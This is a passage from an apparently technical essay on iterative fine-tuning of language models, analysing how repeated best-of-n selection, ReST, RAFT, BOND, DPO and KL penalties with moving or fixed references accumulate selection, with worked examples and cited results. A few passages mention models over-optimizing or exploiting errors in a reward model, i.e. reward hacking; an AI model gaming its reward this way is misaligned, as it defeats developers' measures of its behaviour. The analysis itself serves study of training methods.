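The composition rule assumes that an output keeps its score, so it can fail when scores are noisy. In an example from Štrupl and colleagues, one action always earns 1, while the other earns 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. Starting from an even split, a single round of best-of-1,024 almost always finds a 2 and so picks the second action, which is worse on average. Repeated best-of-2 with fresh scores favours the first action instead, because it wins two thirds of the direct comparisons. Its share rises from 50% to 58% in the first round and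 approaches 100% over further rounds. Repeated best-of-2 is not a general remedy for noise, though, because it favours whichever action wins most comparisons, even if that action's rare losses are disastrous.

### Ties and coarse scores

Rank-based selection stops changing the model when all the model's outputs tie. With a pass/fail reward and a base pass rate of 10%, best-of-2 raises the pass rate to 19%, 34%, 57%, 81%, 97% and 99.9% over six rounds. A yes/no filter reaches the same limit in one round. Best-of-2 is slower because it keeps an output even when both samples fail, so the model trains on some failures.

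How a top-fraction filter handles ties can matter more than the fraction it keeps. If the filter keeps the top half of the outputs in the example, the cutoff falls among outputs with identical scores, because A accounts for 90% of all outputs.

- If the filter fills the remaining places with randomly chosen A's, C's share doubles each round until it reaches 100% in round 7.
- If it keeps every output that scores at least the median, it keeps everything and the loop never starts.
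- If it keeps only outputs that score above the median, it removes A in the first round and B in the second.

Coarse grading can therefore make a rank-based filter act like a fixed threshold. If the test program reports only whether a solution passes at least 80% of its tests, B and C tie, and neither kind of filter will raise C's probability above 10%, even after a thousand exact rounds. If the program reports the exact percentage, B and C no longer tie, and a rank-based filter will make C nearly certain within about ten rounds.

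### ReST's rising thresholds

ReST falls between the two kinds of filter, because its thresholds rise but the developers set them in advance. Conditioning on a reward above 0.7 and then above 0.99 gives the same distribution as conditioning only on a reward above 0.99. In exact rounds, the highest threshold therefore determines the final model, and the lower ones affect only the intermediate models. A second Grow step with the same thresholds would change nothing.

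The rounds in Gulcehre and colleagues' experiments were far from exact. On a German-to-English translation benchmark, one Grow step and four Improve steps raised the model's average reward from 70.9 to 77.8 out of 100. The last Improve step kept only examples that scored above a threshold of at least 90. An exact fit would have raised the average above that threshold for every sentence that had a good enough translation. A second Grow step still added 5.3 points, so limited data and incomplete training could have had large effects.

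As written, the algorithm also has a threshold that changes with the data. It sets the first threshold of each Grow step above the average reward of the current dataset. If developers recalculate that average each time and set no fixed top threshold, selection accumulates quickly. In the example, keeping only above-average outputs removes A in the first round, when the average is 0.532. The average then rises to 0.82, which removes B in the second round, and the loop reaches its limit.

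### Best-of-n in actual methods

The following table places the methods on one scale, the most that $t$ exact rounds can multiply any output's probability.

| Method | Filter | Largest factor after $t$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM | Correct or incorrect | 1 divided by the base pass rate |
| ReST | Preset rising thresholds | 1 divided by the base model's share above the highest threshold used |
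| RAFT | Best of $K$ | $K^t$ |
| Ferbach and colleagues' curation | A person's choice among $K$ | $K^t$ |
| Iterative BOND | Best of $n$ | $n^t$ |

For the first two methods, the limit no longer depends on $t$ once the highest threshold is in use. For the other three, it grows exponentially with $t$ until it exceeds any value the probabilities could reach.

Dong and colleagues intend RAFT to reach the top-scoring answer, and they repeat the rounds until the reward converges. With $K=8$, five exact rounds of RAFT are equivalent to picking the best of 32,768 answers from the starting model. Dong and colleagues also suggest that ranking makes the method more robust to noise in the reward.

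The composition rule gives a rough measure of how much selection a trained model has absorbed. If training has made a model equivalent to the best of $M$ base-model samples, picking the best of $N$ samples from it is like picking the best of $MN$ from the base model. Gulcehre and colleagues found that their best ReST model, picking from fewer than ten samples, matched the original supervised model picking from 200. By this rule, ReST's training made the model equivalent to the best of at least 20 samples from the supervised model. The estimate is crude because ReST's filter is not a best-of-$n$ filter and the training was far from exact.

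Ferbach and colleagues model a person choosing among $K$ images. This is a softer version of best-of-$K$, because the person sometimes picks a worse image. With $K=2$ and the rewards from the example, C's probability grows by a factor of 1.23 in the first round, compared with 1.99 for strict best-of-2. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the person pick the better image more often and raises the factor to 1.96. Ferbach and colleagues describe a small $K$ as a form of regularization, which limits how far training can move the model, but this limit applies to each round separately.

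Iterative BOND is designed to rely on accumulation. BOND (best-of-$N$ distillation) trains a model to produce in one attempt what the base model would produce as the best of $N$ attempts. Sessa and colleagues give three reasons for not just choosing a large $N$.

1. Too large an $N$ eventually over-optimizes the reward model.
2. Sampling $N$ answers for every training example becomes prohibitively expensive.
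3. Large $N$ magnifies errors in estimating an answer's rank. Mistaking the 98th percentile for the 99th changes the answer's weight by about 1% when $N=2$ and by a factor of about 32,000 when $N=1{,}024$.

The iterative version uses a small $n$, such as 2. It trains the model toward the best-of-$n$ distribution of a second model, called the anchor, which starts as a copy of the base model. After a set number of training steps, the current model becomes the new anchor. Because the anchor changes during training, it does not keep the model near its starting point.

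A small $n$ deals with the second and third problems but not the first. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-$N$ solves an RLHF problem with a KL penalty. The reward is essentially the logarithm of the fraction of the base model's outputs that an answer scores at least as high as, and the penalty coefficient is $1/(N-1)$. With repeated best-of-2, the coefficient is 1 after the first round, 1/3 after the second and 1/1,023 after the tenth. Ten rounds of weighting by $e^{r}$, by contrast, are equivalent to using the original reward with a penalty coefficient of 1/10.

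They conjecture that this logarithmic reward is harder to exploit than the usual one, because it penalizes bad answers more than it favours excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises the reward by 2.3, while moving from the 99th to the 99.9th raises it by only 0.009. But the falling penalty coefficient offsets the small gains at the top. By round 10, moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th multiplies an answer's weight by about 10,000, so any protection from the logarithm comes mainly in the early rounds.

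## Moving reference or fixed target

The penalty in iterative BOND weakens over the rounds because the latest model keeps replacing the anchor. With the ordinary RLHF objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty, developers can likewise measure the penalty from the base model throughout or from the latest model in each round. Both procedures use the same formula and produce the same model after one round of exact optimization, but they produce different models after the second.

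### One formula, two reference models

Let $J_\beta(p)$ be the RLHF objective with the base model as the fixed reference. Its solution, the target, is the tilted distribution $p^*(y)=p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(p^*(y)/p_0(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$, and substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$J_\beta(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

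The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is zero only when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique maximum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result this way. The target remains $p^*$ however many rounds the developers run, and extra rounds can only bring the model closer to it.

With a moving reference, round $t+1$ measures the penalty from $p_t$ instead. The same derivation gives

$$p_{t+1}(y)\propto p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad p_t(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}$$

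This is the fixed-target solution with $\beta/t$ in place of $\beta$. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for repeated weighted fine-tuning. Each round applies the full penalty $\beta$, but only to the distance the policy moves in that round.

The table follows the three-output example with $\beta=0.1$ and a moving reference. The last column gives each model's score under the fixed objective, with the penalty measured from the base model.

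| Round | A | B | C | Effective penalty | Fixed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | – | 0.532 |
| 1 | 21.5% | 43.1% | 35.4% | 0.1 | 0.643 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 14.1% | 85.5% | 0.05 | 0.585 |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 0.033 | 0.550 |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 0.04% | over 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.540 |

A fixed-target method stays at the round-1 row. With a moving reference, training continues past that row, and each later round raises the expected reward but makes the model worse by the fixed objective. Dai and Du explain that a KL penalty toward the previous policy shapes the training path, while a penalty toward a fixed policy changes the solution. They also show that in tasks with several steps, the exponent is the sum of the action values of all previous policies instead of one reward multiplied by $t$.

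### Curation as a KL penalty

People who pick their favourites among generated images don't compute a KL penalty, but Ferbach and colleagues show that training on their picks is equivalent to using one when they have very many images to choose from. When people choose among $K$ images, an image $y$ appears among the picks with its old probability multiplied by

$$H(y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}e^{r(y_i)}}\right]$$

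where the average runs over the $K-1$ competing images. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $K$. As $K$ grows, the law of large numbers brings the bottom ever closer to the model's average of $e^{r}$, so in the limit

$$p_{t+1}(y)=p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is Ferbach and colleagues' Lemma 2.1, which assumes that the average is finite and that the model can represent any distribution. The update is the moving-reference round with $\beta=1$, so $t$ rounds of curation match KL-penalized training with $\beta=1/t$. They call the connection surprising because the training step only makes the chosen images more probable, without comparing the model with its starting point.

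The match is only rough for the interfaces people use. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four images per prompt. With $K=4$ and the rewards from the three-output example, C's probability grows by a factor of 1.39 in the first round, compared with 1.59 in the limit. Curation among four images therefore still weakens the effective penalty, but more slowly than $1/t$.

### Counting the same evidence again

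Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the fixed target as a Bayesian posterior, like the result of a single E-step on the base model. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence supplied by the reward, and $\beta$ sets how much that evidence counts. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a very weak one updates the model as if the observation were certainly true.

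With a moving reference, each posterior becomes the next prior, as in repeated E-steps, so each round counts the same evidence again. If 1% of patients have a disease, and a positive test is ten times as likely in patients who have it as in those who don't, the probability of disease after one positive test is 9%. A doctor who rereads the same report and updates again gets 50%, and a third reading gives 91%. These figures would be correct if each reading were a new, independent positive test. Likewise, repeated rounds would be sound inference if each brought a new, independent assessment of the outputs, but a loop that reuses one reward model has only one.

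No fact about the world determines how much evidence a reward of 0.8 carries, so developers have to choose $\beta$, and someone who wants $\beta=0.02$ can get it from five rounds at 0.1. The double counting is a mistake only if they meant to stop at 0.1. But a moving reference loses the separation that Korbak and colleagues value between choosing the distribution the model should have and approximating it. Longer training affects only the approximation when the target is fixed, but with a moving reference it also changes the target, so developers have to choose the number of rounds as deliberately as the penalty.

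Sergey Levine's 2018 review of control as inference describes the broader framework behind this reading. It uses the same success variable as the EM derivation, whose probability grows exponentially with reward, but keeps the prior fixed. If the prior makes all $N$ actions equally likely, the KL penalty equals $\log N$ minus the policy's entropy, so more random policies incur a smaller penalty. Dai and Du show that the best policy in that case keeps a fixed temperature and never becomes deterministic.

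Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward alone collapses the model onto the best output, which they consider undesirable even when the reward is perfect, because a language model should produce varied text. Methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution avoid the collapse. Since some of these methods are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, they conclude that minimizing the divergence is what prevents the collapse.

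The moving reference is a counterexample to the general claim that minimizing a divergence preserves variety. Every M-step minimizes the KL divergence from the reweighted model to the one being trained, yet the loop still collapses onto a single output when that output has the highest reward. Minimizing a divergence preserves variety only if the target preserves it. The argument holds for the methods that Korbak and colleagues discuss because their target is fixed.

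They also concede that their reading doesn't explain why, in the RLHF training of Bai and colleagues (2022), reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The tilt formula accounts for part of this. If the standard deviation of the reward stays near some $\sigma$ as $\beta$ falls, the gain in reward is $\sigma^2/\beta$ and the divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma$ times the square root of twice the divergence. A moving reference passes through the same distributions, so we can't tell from this relationship whether a training run used a moving reference or a fixed target.

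### Which methods have which target

In distribution matching, Muhammad Khalifa, Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman (2021) first write down a target distribution, such as the base model restricted to text without swear words, with the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged. They then train the model to minimize the KL divergence from the target to the model. KL-penalized policy gradients, the usual method in RLHF, minimize the divergence in the other direction. The direction matters when the model can't represent the target exactly. Distribution matching heavily penalizes leaving out text that the target contains, while policy gradients heavily penalize producing text that is improbable under the target.

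Policy gradients draw their samples from the latest model at every step, and yet their target stays fixed, because the base model appears in the reward:

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

At $p=p^*$ this equals $\beta\log Z$ for every output. In the three-output example, it is $0.5+0.143$ for A and $1-0.357$ for C, both 0.643. Every output then has the average value, so the gradient is zero.

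The reference moves in relative entropy policy search (Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altün, 2010), which maximizes reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the policy that generated the latest data. The solution has the familiar exponential form, and the method recalculates $\beta$ in each round to meet the limit. Maximum a posteriori policy optimization, or MPO (Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2018), uses learned action values to build a similar distribution in its E-step, then fits the policy to it in the M-step. Reward-weighted regression and ReST-EM also reweight the latest policy.

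Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, can have either a fixed target or a moving reference. Its loss includes a reference model, and in the iterative version developers either keep the original one or replace it after every round.

| Method | Reference | Where exact training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Base model | The chosen target |
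| KL-penalized policy gradients | Base model | $p_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled |
| Iterative DPO, reference kept | Base model | $p_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled |
| Iterative DPO, reference replaced | Latest model | Highest reward |
| Relative entropy policy search, MPO | Latest policy | Highest reward |
| Reward-weighted regression | Latest policy | Highest weight |
| ReST-EM | Latest model | Base model restricted to correct answers |

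For DPO, the last column assumes that the preferences reflect a fixed reward. A method's settings can also change which column it belongs in. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* shows that the optimum for DiffusionNFT, a training method for image generators, is a single tilted distribution as long as the reference stays fixed.

Some methods update the reference every round and still don't collapse. *FERPO* (2026) minimizes a weighted sum of two divergences, one from the latest policy and one from a fixed distribution proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the estimated value of an action and $\tau$ is a temperature. With equal weights, the initial policy's exponent halves each round, reaching 1/32 after five, and the policy approaches the fixed distribution. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) studies a control problem in which the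 policy adds random probing to its actions. If the latest policy becomes the reference each round, the variance of the probing shrinks roughly as one over the number of rounds. To counter this, the paper tempers the reference before each round, which makes it more random. If tempering raises the reference's probabilities to the power 0.9, the tilt at $\beta=0.1$ levels off at 100 instead of growing without limit.

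Both remedies preserve randomness, but the starting policy's influence fades to nothing. That may suit a controller, though it would be disastrous for a language model, because the base model's probabilities separate fluent text from the far larger number of meaningless strings.

### Fresh samples with a fixed target

Weighted fine-tuning can also keep its target fixed while it samples from the latest model. Shu and colleagues derive the condition from a simple identity: fine-tuning on samples from $q$ with weights $w$ fits the distribution proportional to $q(y)\,w(y)$. To make this product equal $p^*$, the weight must be proportional to

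$$w(y)=\frac{p_0(y)}{q(y)}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The ratio $p_0/q$ is an importance correction for drawing samples from $q$ instead of the base model $p_0$. The ratio is 1 when the samples come from the base model. If they come from the latest model $p_t$ and the developers leave out the ratio, the target becomes $p_t\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the reference moves from $p_0$ to $p_t$. For this reason, Shu and colleagues warn against treating changes in sampling or filtering as only efficiency measures.

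With the correction, a second round doesn't change the model, because every output gets the same weight. After round 1 in the example, C is 35.4 times as probable as under the base model, and A is 0.239 times as probable. C's reward factor is $e^{5}$, or 148, times A's. Dividing each output's reward factor by its change in probability gives a weight of 4.19 for A, B and C.

The cost is variance. If a few samples have very large weights, the rest contribute little, and the batch behaves like a smaller one. Its effective size is

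$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+\chi^2(p^*\,\|\,q)}$$

which uses the chi-squared divergence from the analysis of a single round. The table shows what 1,000 samples are worth for estimating the $\beta=0.1$ target.

| Model that supplies the samples | Effective number of samples |
|---|---|
| Base model | 68 |
| The target itself | 1,000 |
| One uncorrected round past the target | 68 |
| Two uncorrected rounds past the target | 0.6 |

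In the last case, the model almost never writes A, which should make up a fifth of the target. A typical batch contains no A, so reweighting the outputs in that batch can't restore it.

Fresh sampling does help when the target is farther from the base model. For $\beta=0.05$, 1,000 samples from the base model have an effective sample size of 14, while 1,000 corrected samples from the $\beta=0.1$ model have an effective sample size of 473. Developers could therefore move the sampler toward the target in stages while keeping the target fixed. They might need to do this when rewards are pass/fail. Shu and colleagues prove that if the base model passes with probability $p$ and the target passes with probability at least $1-\eta$, $N$ base-model samples have an effective size of at most $Np/(1-\eta)^2$. If the base model passes 1% of the time and the target passes 90% of the time, 1,000 samples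 have an effective size of at most about 12.

Long answers make the correction harder, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the latest model makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more probable, the answer becomes 145 times as probable. Capping the weights reduces the variance but changes the target, because it underweights the outputs whose weights exceeded the cap.

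### Moving targets that stay in place

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, divide training methods by whether the target depends on the current model. They class ordinary fine-tuning and distillation, in which a model imitates a fixed teacher, as non-iterative, and reinforcement learning as iterative. For pass/fail rewards, the target of reinforcement learning is the current model's output distribution restricted to correct answers.

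Classifying a target as dependent on the model does not establish that it moves. Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal update, which trades reward against distance from the current model, preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers. With pass/fail rewards, each round therefore has the same target as the first. So ReST-EM has a fixed target in exact rounds, even though its reference moves. The importance correction would not change this target, because $p_0/p_t$ is the same for every correct answer.

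Because real updates are noisy, whether the reference moves matters somewhat even for pass/fail rewards. Huang and colleagues compare two kinds of self-distillation, where a model trains on its own samples without any selection. If the samples come from a frozen copy, the copy still defines the target, so errors in one step don't change it. If they come from the latest model, each step's sampling error becomes part of the next target. The expected change in the parameters is zero, but Huang and colleagues prove that the expected variety of the outputs falls if a concavity condition holds.

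### What experiments add to the formula

According to the formula, $t$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ are equivalent to a single target with penalty $\beta/t$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their experiments use reference resets, which periodically replace the reference in the KL penalty with the current model. In an appendix, they instead kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to $\beta/i$ at stage $i$. The two schedules have the same ideal optimum, but the fixed reference did not match the resets in practice.

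They attribute the benefit of resets to the path training takes. On a task of summarizing forum posts, resets led training to flatter regions, where small changes in the parameters affect the reward less and the reward model is more accurate. Their theoretical argument assumes continuous actions and a bell-shaped policy, so the support for this explanation in language models is experimental. Still, the result counts against treating a moving reference as simply a weaker penalty, since it can produce a better model than the fixed penalty it matches in theory.

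*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) also favours updating the reference. With the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, iterative DPO with the original reference and a penalty of 0.1 scored 79.9% on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH. Updating the reference raised the scores to 81.7% and 50.1%, even with a less effective penalty of 0.01. The strongest model used an updated reference and a penalty of 0.1. The paper describes the choice as a trade-off between reward and variety, but accuracy on these benchmarks measures only reward.

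*TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences have distorted the latest model, using it as the next reference carries the distortion into the next objective. Accuracy on clean mathematics problems would not reveal this danger.

Shu and colleagues provide some evidence for a fixed target. Their method, BOLT, samples once from the base model and weights the answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled for each prompt. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, it reached 90.7% on GSM8K and 62.0% on MATH. Refit, which weights the same kind of samples by the raw reward, reached 89.2% and 58.4%. GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method that keeps drawing new samples, reached 90.0% and 61.4%. These are single runs, and BOLT's rescaling also gives rarely solved problems as much influence as easy ones, which could explain some or all of its gain over Refit.

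## Restarting from the base model each round

The reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested change the model inside the KL penalty. ReST-EM and STaR instead reset the weights to the base model's in every round, while ReST continues from the latest weights. How completely each round trains the model determines whether restarting does anything to keep the base model as the reference, as if each round applied its selection to $p_0$ afresh.

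### Selection stored in the data

The M-step objective, $\sum_y q(y)\log p_\theta(y)$, depends on the distribution $q$ of the filtered samples but not on the starting weights. If the model can represent any distribution, the only maximum is at $p_\theta=q$, so training that reaches it gives the same distribution from any starting weights. The filtered samples come from the latest model, so $q$ already reflects the filtering from every earlier round.

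In the three-output example with the reward as the weight, A makes up only 4.3% of the training data for round 10. A model that fits these data perfectly answers A 4.3% of the time, whether training starts from the base model or the round-9 model. To make the base model the reference again, developers would have to change the data, either by sampling from the base model or by applying the importance correction $p_0/p_t$.

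Some training pipelines depend on preserving earlier gains when they restart from the base model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world. Its developers first improve a model by reinforcement learning, then have it write four reasoning traces per question. They keep traces that pass several checks, including a reward threshold for the final answer. They then train the clean pre-training checkpoint on the remaining examples, about a million in total, and use the result as the starting point for more reinforcement learning.

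*I-SHEEP* (2024), which trains chat models on their own filtered outputs, reports a similar effect with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5. In the third round, training the base model on the latest round's data gave the highest chat scores. Training it on the larger combined dataset from all the rounds gave lower scores.

Unwanted changes can also survive a restart. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that STaR's later rationales drifted from the style of the original worked examples, and that keeping those examples in the prompt during sampling greatly reduced the drift. Since STaR restarts every round, the drift must have passed from round to round through the rationales.

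### When training stops short of its target

The starting weights matter when training ends before the model fits its data. The following stylized model is only an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose that all the weights are positive and that each round covers a fraction $a$ of the way from its start to its target, measured in log-probability:

$$\log p_{t+1}(y)=(1-a)\log p_{\text{start}}(y)+a\log q_{t+1}(y)+\text{constant}$$

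If the latest model has tilt $s_t$, the target has tilt $s_t+1$. A restarted round begins at the base model, whose tilt is 0, while a continued round begins at $s_t$. The tilts therefore follow

$$\text{restarting: } s_{t+1}=a(s_t+1)\qquad\qquad\text{continuing: } s_{t+1}=s_t+a$$

Continuing from the previous round's model gives a tilt of $s_t=at$ after $t$ rounds, which grows without bound. If each round restarts from the base model and $a<1$, the tilt converges to the solution of $s=a(s+1)$, which is $a/(1-a)$. This limit is 1 for $a=0.5$ and 9 for $a=0.9$. When $a=1$, the two procedures are identical, so restarting has no limit either.

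| Round | Restart, $a=0.5$ | Restart, $a=0.9$ | Continue, $a=0.5$ | Continue, $a=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 5 | 9 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 25 | 45 |
| Limit | 1 | 9 | None | None |

In the three-output example with $a=0.9$, restarting makes little difference at first. After three rounds, the expected reward is 0.591 with restarts and 0.600 without them. After 50 rounds, the model answers C 42% of the time with restarts and more than 99.9% of the time without them.

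When each round's training is incomplete, restarting therefore limits how far the model moves from the base model. The restarted loop ends at the same distribution as training with $\log w$ as the reward and a fixed KL penalty of $(1-a)/a$ toward the base model. For $a=0.9$, the penalty is 0.11. Developers choose a KL penalty directly, but $a$ depends on the learning rate, the number of updates, the stopping rule and how hard the data are to fit. The final tilt is also sensitive to $a$, rising from 9 to 19 when $a$ increases from 0.9 to 0.95.

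Mild selection only slows convergence when rounds are exact, but in a restarted loop with $a$ below 1 it also changes the model the loop converges to. Replacing every weight with its square root halves the final tilt. Mild weights can therefore keep this loop near the base model permanently, provided that training keeps falling short by a similar fraction.

Zelikman and colleagues train for 40 steps in the first round and 20% more in each round than in the last, because they found that training more slowly at first led to a better final model. In their school mathematics experiment, they capped rounds at 7,912 steps, reached in round 30, to limit the running time. A schedule like this probably pushes $a$ toward 1 and weakens the anchor as the loop goes on. Singh and colleagues end each M-step when the reward on held-out validation problems stops improving. This rule can stop training when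 the model starts memorizing the training problems. However, if the validation reward has the same errors as the filter, the reward can keep rising as the model learns to exploit them, and training continues.

The formula fails for a yes/no filter because failing outputs get zero weight. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so moving any fraction of the way there eliminates those outputs. Partial training is better described here as a mixture, in which each round replaces a fraction $a$ of the starting model's probability with the target's. Suppose that 10% of the base model's outputs pass and $a=0.5$. A restarted model then passes 55% of the time after every round, while a continued model reaches 55%, 78% and 89% over three rounds. In both cases the passing outputs keep their base proportions, so for a single prompt the choice of starting model affects only how many failures remain.

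### Forgetting and overfitting

Zelikman and colleagues restart to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the training problems in a way that does not help with new ones. Singh and colleagues restart to limit drift from the base model, because a model that specializes in one task can lose its ability on others, a problem known as forgetting. Neither stated reason has much to do with accumulated selection. Repeated updates to the same weights can cause both overfitting and forgetting, and restarting keeps the final model only one round of updates away from the base model.

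Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the base model each round with continuing from the previous round's weights, using PaLM 2-S*, a coding model. They trained both versions on the APPS programming problems and tested them on APPS and on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. The two versions did about equally well on APPS, but the restarted one did substantially better on HumanEval.

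This is direct evidence about transfer, but from one model and one pair of benchmarks. It is weak evidence about tilt, because the filter was pass/fail and the benchmarks count only correct answers, so a model that had come to rely on one style of solution could score as well as one that used many. Singh and colleagues also found no major loss on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied tasks, but there they compared the restarted models only with the base models. Restarting did not remove overfitting either, since the APPS test scores fell in the second round.

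Two other papers favour restarting from the base model. *LLM2LLM* (2024) repeatedly adds generated examples to a small set of original ones, without selecting for reward. Restarting improved accuracy by up to 9% over continuing from the previous round's weights. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting when the same weights are trained on the original examples in every round. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) ran its loop once from the base model and once from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning data. The second run reached 96% of the first one's performance on average. The paper concludes that each round should start from a new base model, but its experiment compared two initial checkpoints and did not test restarting against continuing.

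In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy on the target task. They ran STaR with and without restarts on six reasoning datasets, using Qwen 2.5 3B for GSM8K and Llama 3.2 3B for the other five. They repeated the comparison with a variant that trains on every correct sample instead of a preset number. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, from each run's best round.

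| Dataset | Preset number, restart | Preset number, continue | All correct samples, restart | All correct samples, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 71.6 | 73.2 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.0 |
| CLadder | 53.4 | 94.2 | 53.8 | 94.2 |
| Adversarial NLI | 61.0 | 64.8 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| SVAMP | 71.0 | 71.5 | 57.5 | 74.0 |

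Continuing from the latest weights beat restarting in all twelve comparisons, but CLadder distorts the averages. Its questions about cause and effect have yes-or-no answers, so guessing scores about 50%, and the restarted models did barely better. B-STaR, which also continues from the latest weights, scored only 52.8% on CLadder, so continuing was evidently not enough to do much better than guessing. Without CLadder, the average gain from continuing is 1.9 points with the preset number of samples and 6.3 points with all correct samples.

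Continuing also gives a model more training in total. With the preset numbers, the first round uses 320 examples and each later round uses 20% more than the one before. After round 10, a restarted model has trained on about 1,650 examples, while a continued one has trained on about 8,300. Some of the advantage of continuing may therefore come from the restarted models being undertrained. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the results do not contradict the loss of transfer that Singh and colleagues found.

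### Evidence on accumulated selection

Measuring the effect on tilt would require an experiment with graded rewards or a rank-based filter, since a pass/fail filter stops selecting once every output passes. Both versions would need the same amount of training per round and enough rounds to diverge, and the experimenters would have to track distance from the base model as well as accuracy. None of the comparisons above has this design, but two studies come closer by measuring how often a model shows a particular characteristic.

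In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematics solutions in three recognizable formats, two of them code and one ordinary prose. When they applied PPO to a 150-million-parameter model, it switched almost entirely to one of the code formats within the first pass over the training problems. They also ran three rounds of expert iteration with restarts. In each round, the latest model generated 64 solutions per problem, and they fine-tuned the base model on the correct ones after removing duplicates. This moved the model only modestly toward the same format, and its accuracy stayed below the PPO-trained model's.

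Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that restarting explains the slower shift and may help preserve variety, but they did not test a version that continues from the latest weights. Removing duplicates could have had a similar effect, because a solution the model writes 30 times then counts no more than one it writes once. The model shifted despite the restarts, as expected if the training data preserve the effects of selection.

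Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared the two starting points in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave each model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about human nature, and trained each generation on its predecessor's outputs. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

Roe and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning experiments restarted every round and had no reward filter, so they tested only whether the trait would survive copying. In the partial-fit illustration, equal weights add no tilt, and each restarted round multiplies the initial tilt toward the trait by $a$. After 20 rounds, 12% of it remains if $a=0.9$ and 82% if $a=0.99$. In the experiments, as in the illustration, traits mostly faded or held steady, and they held better when each round used more samples. Some lasted for at least 20 rounds. Traits occasionally grew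 stronger, which the illustration does not predict, but in supervised fine-tuning on chat answers the growth usually vanished when the run was repeated with new random seeds.

Roe and colleagues compared restarting from the base model each round with continuing from the latest weights, using a loop based on DPO. In each training pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, to imitate users who always prefer the newer version. Traits grew over a wide range of settings when training continued from the latest weights, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly did not grow when every round restarted. They therefore recommend that developers limit how many successive rounds of preference training they run on the same weights.

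However, restarting from the base model changed both the starting weights and the DPO penalty. Roe and colleagues used each round's starting model as the reference in the penalty, so restarting replaced a moving reference with a fixed one. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

Nor would both changes together stop the growth if training were complete. With unlimited data, a perfect fit to these pairs gives

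$$p_{t+1}(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_t(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the initial model. After a restart, $p_{\text{ref}}=p_0$, so each round divides the existing tilt toward the trait by $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, one of the values they used, the tilt would grow tenfold per round. The traits stayed level because training stopped far short of that solution. In the one restarted configuration where a trait did grow, Roe and colleagues had combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, which should bring training closer to a full fit. Even there, the growth ended after the second round.

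## What limited samples and imperfect training change

The theorems on repeated rounds assume that every output with a positive probability influences the next model, but a real round uses only the outputs sampled. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each MATH problem. A solution that the model produces 1% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 32 samples, since $0.99^{32}\approx0.72$, and fine-tuning cannot reinforce a solution missing from the data.

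### Outputs and prompts that drop out

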